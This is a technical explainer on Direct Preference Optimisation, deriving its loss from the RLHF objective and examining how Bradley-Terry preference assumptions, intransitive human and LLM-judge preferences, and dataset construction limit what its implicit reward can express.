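# The limits of Direct Preference Optimisation: what its reward can express and how far it can be changed

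## What was DPO designed to simplify, and how does it work?

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a replacement for the longer procedure then in use, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate network to predict which answers people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that this network scores highly. DPO skips both steps and fits the language model directly to the labelled pairs, using a loss function close to ordinary logistic regression. Under certain assumptions, this produces the same model that RLHF would reach with perfect optimisation.

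DPO relies heavily on those assumptions. It is derived from the RLHF objective in a few lines of algebra, so we need to start with RLHF to see where the assumptions enter.

### Learning from comparisons

Given a prompt x, a language model writes a response y one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In preference training, the language model is called the policy, and π is its distribution over responses to each prompt.

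Pretraining on web text produces a policy that continues web text, not one that answers questions well. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) tries to fix this by training the model on good answers written by people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explained why that falls short. Maximum-likelihood training does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a slightly worse synonym, and it trains the model to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones. The team, at OpenAI, therefore asked people to pick the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and released 64,832 of these judgements. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the approach from summaries to general instructions and produced InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses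 to each prompt. Every pair in a ranking counts as a comparison, so a ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons.

However the data are collected, each example consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l (w for winning, l for losing). The judgements are noisy; for example, InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A model of such data therefore has to give the probability that one response is preferred to another, and nearly everyone in this field uses the same model.

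That model is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every response a score r(x,y) and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The difference in scores therefore equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1−p)). Statisticians call the increasing function that turns a score difference into a choice probability the link function, and the sigmoid is one choice among several. Chess ratings use the same formula in different units. Human preferences between texts need not follow this curve, and people have found many ways in which they might not.

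### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF begins by fitting the scores. Developers take a copy of the SFT model, swap its last layer for one that outputs a single number, and train this explicit reward model, r_φ, to make the observed choices likely. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l)),

which is small when the preferred response has a much higher score than the other. Only the difference between the two scores appears in it. Add 10 to the score of every response to some prompt, and the loss stays exactly where it was. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this slack by shifting the rewards until the annotators' own demonstrations averaged zero. It looks like a piece of housekeeping at this point, but DPO turns out to hang on it.

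With the reward model in hand, developers train the policy to maximise

E[r_φ(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts from the dataset and responses from π. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that π generates. It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as π puts weight on responses that are improbable under π_ref. The number β > 0 sets the price of moving away, and the whole second term goes by the name of KL penalty.

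Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for using a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the model it started from. The penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. They also tested the effect of weakening the penalty by training policies against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, then asking people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under stronger optimisation, human ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences.

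Ordinary gradient ascent cannot maximise this objective, because generating text means picking discrete tokens, and that choice has no derivative. Training therefore uses reinforcement learning, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty. An update then makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more probable. Another network, called the critic or value function, estimates the expected score. PPO clips the update so that one batch cannot move the policy very far.

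### Cost and instability

So PPO runs four networks at once. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists them as the minimum: the policy in training, the frozen reference, the reward model and the critic. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), they need nearly four times as much memory as the policy alone, and above 7 billion parameters engineers often have to split the models across many GPUs. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) describes a workaround that kept only the SFT model in memory in full and added a small set of extra weights to it for each of the other three networks. *Efficient RLHF* omits experiments with PPO on all of a model's weights because of their "extreme cost". Stiennon and colleagues reported about 320 GPU-days for the reinforcement learning of one model with 6.7 billion parameters. A good part of such a run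 is spent generating text, since PPO needs fresh responses from the current policy at every round.

The other complaint was that it often failed even after several attempts. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable, so they used one with 6 billion, even for their largest policy. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) documents a failure called pattern collapse, in which plain PPO over-optimises the policy until it is stuck in fixed ways of writing. Normalising and clipping the rewards helped, but some settings that looked stable showed the same warning trends, which suggested that they too would collapse in a longer run. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* cites reports that trace the instability to large swings in the average and range of the reward model's scores. Careful, experienced teams can fix much of this,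 but in early 2023 there were few such teams outside the largest laboratories.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues asked whether the reinforcement learning was necessary at all. Their derivation has four steps.

**Solve for the best policy.** Take a single prompt, let r be any reward function, and allow π to be any probability distribution over responses. The objective is then the average, over responses from π, of

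r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

Now multiply each reference probability by exp(r(x,y)/β), so that responses with high reward gain weight. These products do not sum to one. Call their sum Z(x) (physicists know it as a partition function) and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

A line of algebra turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π and π_r are the same. So π_r is the unique best policy. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to earlier work in reinforcement learning.

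Why had nobody simply computed π_r, then? Because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ responses of just twenty tokens. On a toy problem the sum is easy, though. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, with β = 1:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log of optimal over reference |
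|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.79, and dividing each entry by Z gives the optimal policy. Response C, the least likely at the start, is now the most likely. A has the worst reward but keeps nearly a fifth of the probability, because the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference. A policy that always answers C would get the full reward of 2, minus a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, for a net score of 0.39. The reference policy has no penalty and scores 0.70. The optimal policy scores 1.03, which equals log Z, as the formula implies. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. At β = 0.5 response C would get 80% of the probability, and at β = 5 only 26%.

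**Turn the formula around.** If a reward determines its optimal policy, an optimal policy should reveal the reward behind it. Taking logarithms of the formula for π_r and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last column of the table shows the first term on the right. Its values are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 for rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Each value is 1.03 below its reward, so the gaps between neighbouring responses are still 1.

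**Compare two responses to the same prompt.** Under the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two scores matters. The unwanted term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it is the same for both responses and it drops out of the difference. What remains is

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π_r(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − β log(π_r(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))).

Here the slack that Ouyang and colleagues had to tidy away does something useful. The impossible sum was sitting in exactly the part of the reward that comparisons leave undetermined. (If annotators compared answers to different prompts, the two sums would differ and the trick would fail.)

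**Fit the policy by maximum likelihood.** The last formula gives the probability of a human choice in terms of a policy and a reference, with no reward model in it. So one can put in the language model that one wants to train, π_θ, with adjustable weights θ, and choose the weights that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

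This is the reward-model loss from RLHF, except that the implicit reward, β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), replaces the score from a separate network. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference policy. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one, and the loss is small when the margin is large and positive.

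The DPO loss is easy to compute. The training code runs both responses through both models, adds up the token log-probabilities, and applies a sigmoid. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF and post-training, Lambert writes the loss in four lines of Python. DPO uses two networks, one of them frozen, where PPO uses four. It also doesn't need to generate text during training, because the comparisons can come from a fixed dataset, whereas PPO uses on-policy data, meaning responses from the model being trained.

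The original recipe was to sample pairs of responses from the SFT model, have people label them, and use the same SFT model as π_ref. But most people wanted to reuse public comparison data, often from models they did not have. Rafailov and colleagues suggested that they first fine-tune a model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference, so that it at least resembles the source of the data. They also extended the loss from pairs to full rankings, where Z(x) still cancels, using the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item.

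DPO has no separate KL penalty, but the penalty still acts indirectly through the ratio to π_ref and through β. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another 88% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2. With β = 0.1, the default in the original paper, the two log-ratios must differ by 20 to match that preference. With β = 0.5, they need to differ by only 4. A difference of 20 multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by nearly half a billion, but in a long response it can be made up of small changes across a hundred tokens or more. As in RLHF, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. However, PPO penalises divergence throughout training, on responses generated by the current policy, whereas DPO never measures it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by two independent researchers (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), says that DPO enforces the KL constraint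 only at the optimal solution, not during the training that leads there.

### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss is the direction in which a small change of the weights alters the loss fastest, and a training step moves the weights the opposite way. For DPO such a step pushes up the log-probability of y_w and pushes down that of y_l. The strength of the push is β times

σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w),

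which is the probability that the current policy, read as a Bradley-Terry model, gives to the wrong answer. When training starts, π_θ equals π_ref, all implicit rewards are zero, and every pair has a weight of one half. A pair that the policy already orders correctly by a margin of 2 has a weight of 0.12. One that it orders wrongly by the same margin has a weight of 0.88. Training effort thus goes to the pairs that the policy still gets wrong.

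The same weights determine where training settles. The scores of responses A and C in the table differ by 2, so annotators choose C in 88% of comparisons. Once the margin in favour of C reaches 2, each label for C has a weight of 0.12 and these labels make up 88% of the total, while each label for A has a weight of 0.88 and these make up the other 12%. The two kinds of label push the margin in opposite directions and cancel on average, so the policy stays at the margin that reproduces the annotators' actual frequencies. Statisticians call such a loss proper, meaning that its average is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.

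The method fails without the weighting. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of dispreferred ones. On Reddit posts, it produced a few sensible words and then "when when when" for the rest of the summary. They attributed this to the baseline minimising likelihood without any constraint. It keeps pushing a dispreferred response down just as hard even when that response is already far less likely than the preferred one, whereas DPO would by then give it a weight close to zero.

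The derivation also partly explains why PPO was so unstable. The term β log Z(x) doesn't affect which policy is best, but Rafailov and colleagues pointed out that without it, the gradient estimates in reinforcement learning can vary widely between samples. PPO practitioners approximate the term with a critic, which is hard to train, or with the score of a single human-written answer. DPO's implicit reward already includes the normalisation, so it needs no such baseline.

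### The equivalence theorem and its conditions

The DPO paper's subtitle claims that a language model "is secretly a reward model". An explicit reward model can output any number for any response, whereas an implicit reward has to come from probabilities that sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this constraint does not limit the rewards the language model can express, in the following sense.

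Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same Bradley-Terry preferences, because this amount cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. They also have the same optimal policy under the RLHF objective, because the amount shifts the reward of every response to a prompt equally. The theorem is that every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for some policy π.

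The proof follows directly from the derivation, because subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r leaves the implicit reward of r's optimal policy. Each class contains exactly one implicit reward, since shifting it up or down would give "probabilities" that no longer sum to one. In the three-response example, the rewards (0, 1, 2), (10, 11, 12) and (−1.03, −0.03, 0.97) all belong to the same class, but only the last is an implicit reward.

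So restricting DPO to implicit rewards loses no generality, and minimising its loss is equivalent to fitting a reward model and then solving the reinforcement learning problem exactly. This holds only if several conditions are met at once.

- Human preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model for some score. If they do not, DPO still returns a policy, but no "true reward" exists for that policy to be optimal for. Statisticians speak of misspecification when no member of the assumed family of models generates the data.
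- The policy must be free to take any form. In the proof, π ranges over all distributions, whereas a real network can reach only those that some setting of its weights produces, its policy class. The policy that the theorem promises may lie outside that class.
- The reference policy must give every response a probability above zero, which the theorem states as an explicit assumption. Otherwise the implicit reward divides by zero. A standard language model does give every token some probability, so the condition usually holds on paper. Raheja and Pochhi's survey adds a more practical worry, that the implicit reward is badly calibrated wherever the reference probability is very small.
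- There must be enough data, and of the right kind. If no annotator ever compared response C with A or B, a billion comparisons of A with B would leave C's score unknown. Rafailov and colleagues appeal here to known results on the consistency of Bradley-Terry estimates (their convergence to the truth as data accumulate), which come with assumptions of their own about how the comparisons are distributed.

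An RLHF pipeline also depends on some of these assumptions. Its reward model normally assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and learns from a finite sample. But DPO uses a single set of weights as both reward model and policy, while RLHF uses separate networks, so their errors need not take the same form.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of at most 6 billion parameters. The results persuaded people to try the method, though later comparisons now matter more.

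The most controlled of the three tests used a reward that the researchers knew exactly, an existing classifier's score for positive sentiment. GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews from openings of two to eight tokens. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them by classifier score, which gave six pairs per opening and 150,000 in all. They then made 22 training runs, varying the method and how conservative the training was, and recorded the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference every 100 steps. DPO obtained more reward than PPO at every level of divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that used the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model.

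In the last comparison, PPO used the true reward and didn't need to learn one from preferences, so its shortfall must come from the optimisation. DPO's advantage on this task was therefore at least partly due to the difficulty of running PPO well. The continuation with the higher classifier score was always labelled as preferred, so the labels had none of the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

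For summarisation, the team used the Reddit comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned version of the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make word choice more random, PPO's win rate fell as low as that of the untuned GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO's highest win rate also exceeded that of "best of N", which samples N answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The team reported that it had hardly tuned β.

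A four-point gap with a language model as judge is weak evidence, so the team also asked people to compare the summaries. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries (at temperature 0.25) to PPO's best in 58% of cases. GPT-4's preference between the same two sets depended on the prompt. It preferred DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked which summary captured the important points, and 54% of the time when the prompt also asked for conciseness. The team used the second prompt for its main results because it matched the human judgements more closely overall. Human raters agreed with each other on only 65% of these comparisons, so the two sets of summaries must have been hard to tell apart.

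The same two policies then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25, compared with 26% and 23% for PPO's. DPO's lead was larger than on Reddit, even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts.

The dialogue experiment is the weakest as a comparison with RLHF. It used Anthropic's public set of 170,000 conversations, each of which ends in a preferred and a dispreferred reply. No matching SFT model was available, so the team fine-tuned the open model Pythia-2.8B on the preferred replies and used that as the reference. On single-turn conversations, again judged by GPT-4, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's preferred replies, and it did about as well as the best of 128 samples or better.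 But the team did not train its own PPO model. It tried one that others had published, found no prompt or temperature at which that model beat plain Pythia-2.8B, and used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. The experiment therefore does not show whether DPO matches a well-run RLHF pipeline in conversation.

Rafailov and colleagues left three questions open: how DPO generalises beyond its training data compared with an explicit reward model, whether it would work in models orders of magnitude larger, and whether a slight decline in performance late in the dialogue training was a form of the over-optimisation seen in RLHF.

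According to Lambert, the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open models and most supposedly aligned open models had only been through supervised fine-tuning. Nobody found the right data and settings for DPO until about the autumn. Then two openly released models, Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, showed that it worked, and many variants followed. Lambert now describes DPO as one of several interchangeable optimisers within post-training pipelines that run through many rounds of feedback. Raheja and Pochhi cite later studies that qualify the 2023 paper's comparison with PPO, finding that PPO did better when the preference data lacked diversity.

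## What must preferences look like for the Bradley-Terry model to hold?

DPO is equivalent to RLHF only if human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The model requires that people who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. It also fixes how often they should prefer A to C, given how often they prefer A to B and B to C. Many sensible preferences don't meet this second requirement.

### Log-odds must add up

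Suppose annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, and B over C 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds of a preference are the difference between two scores, so the log-odds for A over C must equal the sum of those for A over B and B over C. A 60% preference has log-odds of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, so the sum is 0.811, which the sigmoid converts to a 69% preference for A over C. If annotators choose A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three figures, even though all three preferences agree with the ranking A, B, C.

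The Bradley-Terry model places a strict constraint on preferences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that a full table of preference probabilities for n responses has n(n−1)/2 free entries, while the model has only n−1 free parameters. For ten responses, the model must describe 45 probabilities with 9 parameters.

Some conditions on preferences are looser than Bradley-Terry. One of the least restrictive is weak stochastic transitivity, which Toyoda (2026) studies in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. It requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Given the same two results, strong stochastic transitivity requires that A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple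 latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that the strong version holds in every model, including Bradley-Terry, where a choice compares two scores after adding independent random noise to each, whatever the noise's distribution.

Every row of the table has A preferred to B 60% of the time and B preferred to C 60% of the time. Only the preference rate between A and C varies. The last column is the sum of the log-odds for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

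| A beats C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley-Terry | Log-odds around the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | holds | holds | fails | −0.29 |
| 69% | holds | holds | holds | 0 |
| 60% | holds | holds | fails | 0.41 |
| 55% | holds | fails | fails | 0.61 |
| 40% | fails | fails | fails | 1.22 |

Only the bottom row contains a cycle. The 75% row would fit a model with scores and some link function other than the sigmoid. The 60% row would not fit any strictly increasing link function, because the score gap from A to C is twice the gap from A to B, so the probability of preferring A to C would have to be higher than that of preferring A to B.

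### Triangle-curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the last column of that table into a general measure of how badly preferences fit. Write f(y₁,y₂) for the log-odds that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂, given some prompt. The curl of a triangle of responses is

f(y₁,y₂) + f(y₂,y₃) + f(y₃,y₁).

If scores exist, every f is a difference of scores, so the terms of the curl cancel to zero. The converse also holds. If the curl is zero on every triangle that includes some fixed response y₀, then the scores s(y) = f(y,y₀) satisfy f(y,y′) = s(y) − s(y′). So scores exist exactly when the curl is zero on every triangle.

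The curl can be positive or negative, so Wills and colleagues square it and average over prompts and random triples of responses. They call this average the triangle-curl, I. It depends on the preferences and on which responses get compared, but not on the model being trained.

Their main theorem says what a non-zero I costs. Excess risk is the average DPO loss minus the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach, including one that is free to give every pair its own probability. For the best score function in a given class,

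excess risk ≤ (approximation error)/8 + I/24.

The approximation error is the average squared distance between the score differences that the class can produce and those of an ideal score. That ideal score is the average log-odds of a response against a randomly drawn alternative, and its differences come closest to the true log-odds in the least-squares sense. There is also a lower bound:

excess risk ≥ δ²I/6,

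which needs the true probabilities and the model's predictions all to lie between δ and 1−δ.

Both bounds assume that the two responses in a comparison are independent draws from one distribution and that swapping their order makes no difference. The log-odds must also have a finite average square, so no preference can be certain, which excludes the noiseless labels in the original DPO paper's sentiment experiment. The two bounds can be far apart. At δ = 0.1 the lower one is I/600, 25 times smaller than I/24, so the theorem proves that the loss has a floor but gives only a rough estimate of its value.

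A larger network reduces the approximation error but does not change I. Wills and colleagues prove this for score functions built from ReLU networks, a simple standard design, when the ideal score varies smoothly with its input. They then clip the scores to a fixed range to get the lower bound. If preferences are also bounded away from certainty, no amount of depth or width takes the excess risk below that bound. More data doesn't either, because sampling error is a separate term added to the other two.

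The theorem gives little support for any particular network size, because the rate of improvement it guarantees is extremely slow. With 1,000 input dimensions and the smoothest case the theorem covers, halving the bound on the approximation error requires multiplying the product of depth and width by roughly 2²⁵⁰. But the floor doesn't depend on that rate.

### A cycle that leaves DPO where it started

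Three responses form a symmetric cycle if annotators choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

When all the scores are equal, the comparisons with B push A's score up as strongly as the comparisons with C push it down. The same balance holds for the scores of B and C, so no score changes. Because the loss is a convex function of the scores, equal scores minimise it. Since probabilities sum to one, only the reference policy gives every response the same implicit reward, so it minimises DPO's loss however many labels the annotators supply.

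With equal scores, DPO gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so its loss is log 2, or 0.693 nats per comparison (nats are the units of loss when logarithms are natural). Predicting the true probability for each pair would reduce the loss to 0.637. DPO therefore misses the entire possible improvement over 50% predictions, which is about 0.057 nats per comparison.

We can also check the theorem on this example. Wills and colleagues draw both responses independently, so a third of the draws here pair a response with itself, where no model can predict better than chance. These draws lower the average excess to 0.038 nats. The triangle-curl is 0.96, for which the theorem gives a lower bound just under 0.018 and an upper bound of 0.040.

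Staying at the reference is arguably a reasonable answer to this cycle, since no response is better supported than the others. But this result depends on comparing all three pairs equally often. Suppose the dataset has twice as many comparisons of A with B, while the annotators' preferences stay the same. The best-fitting scores now rank A first, C second and B last, with A ahead of B by 0.27. At β = 0.1, the policy that fits those scores raises the odds of A relative to B about fifteenfold.

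Violations without a cycle are much less harmful. In the example with 60% for all three pairs, and equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores predict 57%, 57% and 63%. They put the responses in the right order, and the excess loss is about 0.002 nats, a twenty-fifth of the excess loss with the cycle.

### From the loss to the policy

Excess loss measures error in predicted probabilities, but users care about what the policy does. Wills and colleagues connect the two through contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the policy gives a higher ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's than the reference policy does. Unchanged ratios get half credit. Wills and colleagues show that the shortfall from the best possible accuracy is at most √(2 × excess loss). For the 2/3 cycle, counting only distinct pairs, the bound is 0.34 and the actual shortfall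 is 0.17, from 67% down to 50%.

Minimising the loss is guaranteed to maximise accuracy for predictors that can treat each pair separately, but DPO has to derive its predictions from scores, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. In the cycle, a policy that arbitrarily ranked A above B above C, by any margin, would agree with the annotators on 56% of comparisons, while DPO's optimum achieves 50%.

Contextual preference accuracy is also a narrow measure of a policy. Suppose the reference gives the preferred response a probability of 1% and the other 50%, and training changes these to 2% and 49%. This counts as a success, though the policy still writes the worse response far more often. It would also count as a success if both probabilities fell, as long as that of the worse response fell by a larger factor. Wills and colleagues state that the measure does not show that the quality of generated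 text has improved.

### Which datasets fit the model

So far the question has been what annotators' preferences look like. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset instead. For a given prompt, let P(y,y′) be the probability that a random entry has y as the winner and y′ as the loser. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fits the data exactly when there is a positive function h with

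P(y,y′)/P(y′,y) = h(y)/h(y′)

for every pair that occurs. This is additivity again, with odds in place of log-odds: the logarithm of h is the score.

The condition is hard to check directly, but Pukdee and colleagues found a way of collecting data that guarantees it. If the winners come from one distribution, p₊, and the losers independently from another, p₋, then the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model with the score log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). Conversely, any preferences that fit the model could have come from a dataset built this way, though the actual dataset may have been built differently.

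Developers can arrange such independence by taking all the winners from a strong model and all the losers from a weak one. The score then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce a given response. It would fit perfectly even if people's own preferences among those responses were cyclic, so the fit is little evidence of what anybody prefers.

Pukdee and colleagues warn about the opposite practice, making the preferred response by editing the rejected one. The preferred response then depends on the rejected one, which breaks the independence and suggests that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit. This doesn't prove that the model fails, since data without independence can still satisfy the ratio condition.

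When preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, training settles on the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. That weighting moved the scores in the lopsided version of the cycle. To test this, Pukdee and colleagues built two synthetic sets of preferences over 16 items, one that followed Bradley-Terry and one that didn't, with the same best-fitting scores. They trained small networks on between 128 and 131,072 comparisons, and the learned scores approached the best-fitting ones in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 for the set that followed Bradley-Terry. For the other set it fell only from 0.102 to 0.066, and most of the remaining error was misfit that more data would not remove.

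### How common are violations?

Strict cycles seem to be uncommon in the verdicts of capable AI judges, but milder violations turn up almost wherever researchers test for them with enough repeated comparisons. There don't seem to be good published rates of either for people comparing model answers.

Violations of Bradley-Terry are hard to detect partly because noise alone can produce cycles. The earlier preference rates of 60%, 60% and 69% fit the model exactly, but if we collect one label for each pair, the three labels will form a cycle 22% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, cycles are equally likely in either direction, because the odds around the triangle multiply to one. Telling a real violation from chance takes many judgements of the same pair.

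Human judgements are noisy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of model responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, which is the rate that would be expected if each person had an 80% chance of picking their usual favourite on each occasion. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. These results are compatible with Bradley-Terry, which predicts that people will be least consistent about close pairs.

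Toyoda cites reports of real intransitivity going back to a 1969 study by the psychologist Amos Tversky, as well as cycles in e-sports results. He notes that failing to detect a violation is not evidence that preferences are transitive. His test instead takes intransitivity as the assumption to reject. His simulations used between 100 and 900 comparisons of every pair, which gives some idea of how much data the test needs.

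An annotator could plausibly produce a preference cycle by switching criteria between comparisons. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes an annotator who ranks sentence 1 over 2 and 2 over 3 for grammar, then prefers 3 to 1 because it reads more fluently. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) uses the same switch to construct four test sets of cycles, with 216 to 363 examples each, from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. These test sets show that cycles are easy to build from realistic ratings, but not how often annotators produce them unprompted. Pooling preferences across people can also create cycles. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that people with consistent individual rankings can form a majority cycle that no reward model captures.

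Developers also use language models as judges, to label preference data and evaluate other models, and researchers can query these judges as often as they like. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers to the AlpacaEval instructions from four trios of models. They ran each comparison in both orders, repeated it, and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three models were of similar quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the range was 20.9% to 22.9%, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions for 20 models, they found no cycles.

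Both judges are now old. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.4-mini and several small open models, on school reading texts and student essays. If a judge changed its verdict when the order was reversed, Brocai and Becker counted the pair as a tie. They found no strict cycles. In at most 4.9% of triples, the judge preferred A to B and B to C but tied A with C. Triples where the judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C were far more common, at 3.6% to 29.3%. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, had the two highest of those rates, and no other judge exceeded 13.8%.

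Those last cases are hardly a problem for Bradley-Terry. Two gaps that are each too small for a judge to detect can add up to one it can detect, as the scores imply. Brocai and Becker make a similar argument about inconsistency on close pairs in general. Their tie rule also removes many of the verdicts that might otherwise have formed cycles, so the zero is partly a result of their method. Published rates differ a good deal because of such choices. For example, the "non-transitivity ratio" in *TrustJudge* (2025) counts violations that involve ties as well as true cycles.

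A lack of cycles does not prove that preferences are stable either. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues point out in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) that a judge that picked a new random ranking on every run would never produce a cycle within a run. When they had three language models prioritise homeless households and emergency patients, Llama was the most consistent within a run, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable from one run to the next.

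Another way to test the model is to check whether its scores predict new verdicts. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) fitted Bradley-Terry scores to some of an AI judge's comparisons and tested them on others, against a baseline that used each pair's raw win rate. After a truncation step that kept only part of the data, the scores predicted no worse than the baseline. This supports the model as an approximation, but it is weaker evidence that the model is true, because raw win rates need many more parameters and suffer more from noise.

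The most demanding test so far found evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight language models to compare every pair from sets of 50 items, using four wordings of the question, both orders and repeated samples. The models had to say which joke was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers measured how far the results fell short of strong stochastic transitivity, and compared this with the shortfall that sampling noise would cause if each item had a single score. In nearly all cases, noise could not explain the shortfall. When they kept the wording and order fixed, the violations remained significant for every model on every task.

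In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The test checks for strong transitivity, so failing it rules out every model with one score per item and independent noise, even if another link function replaces the sigmoid. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better.

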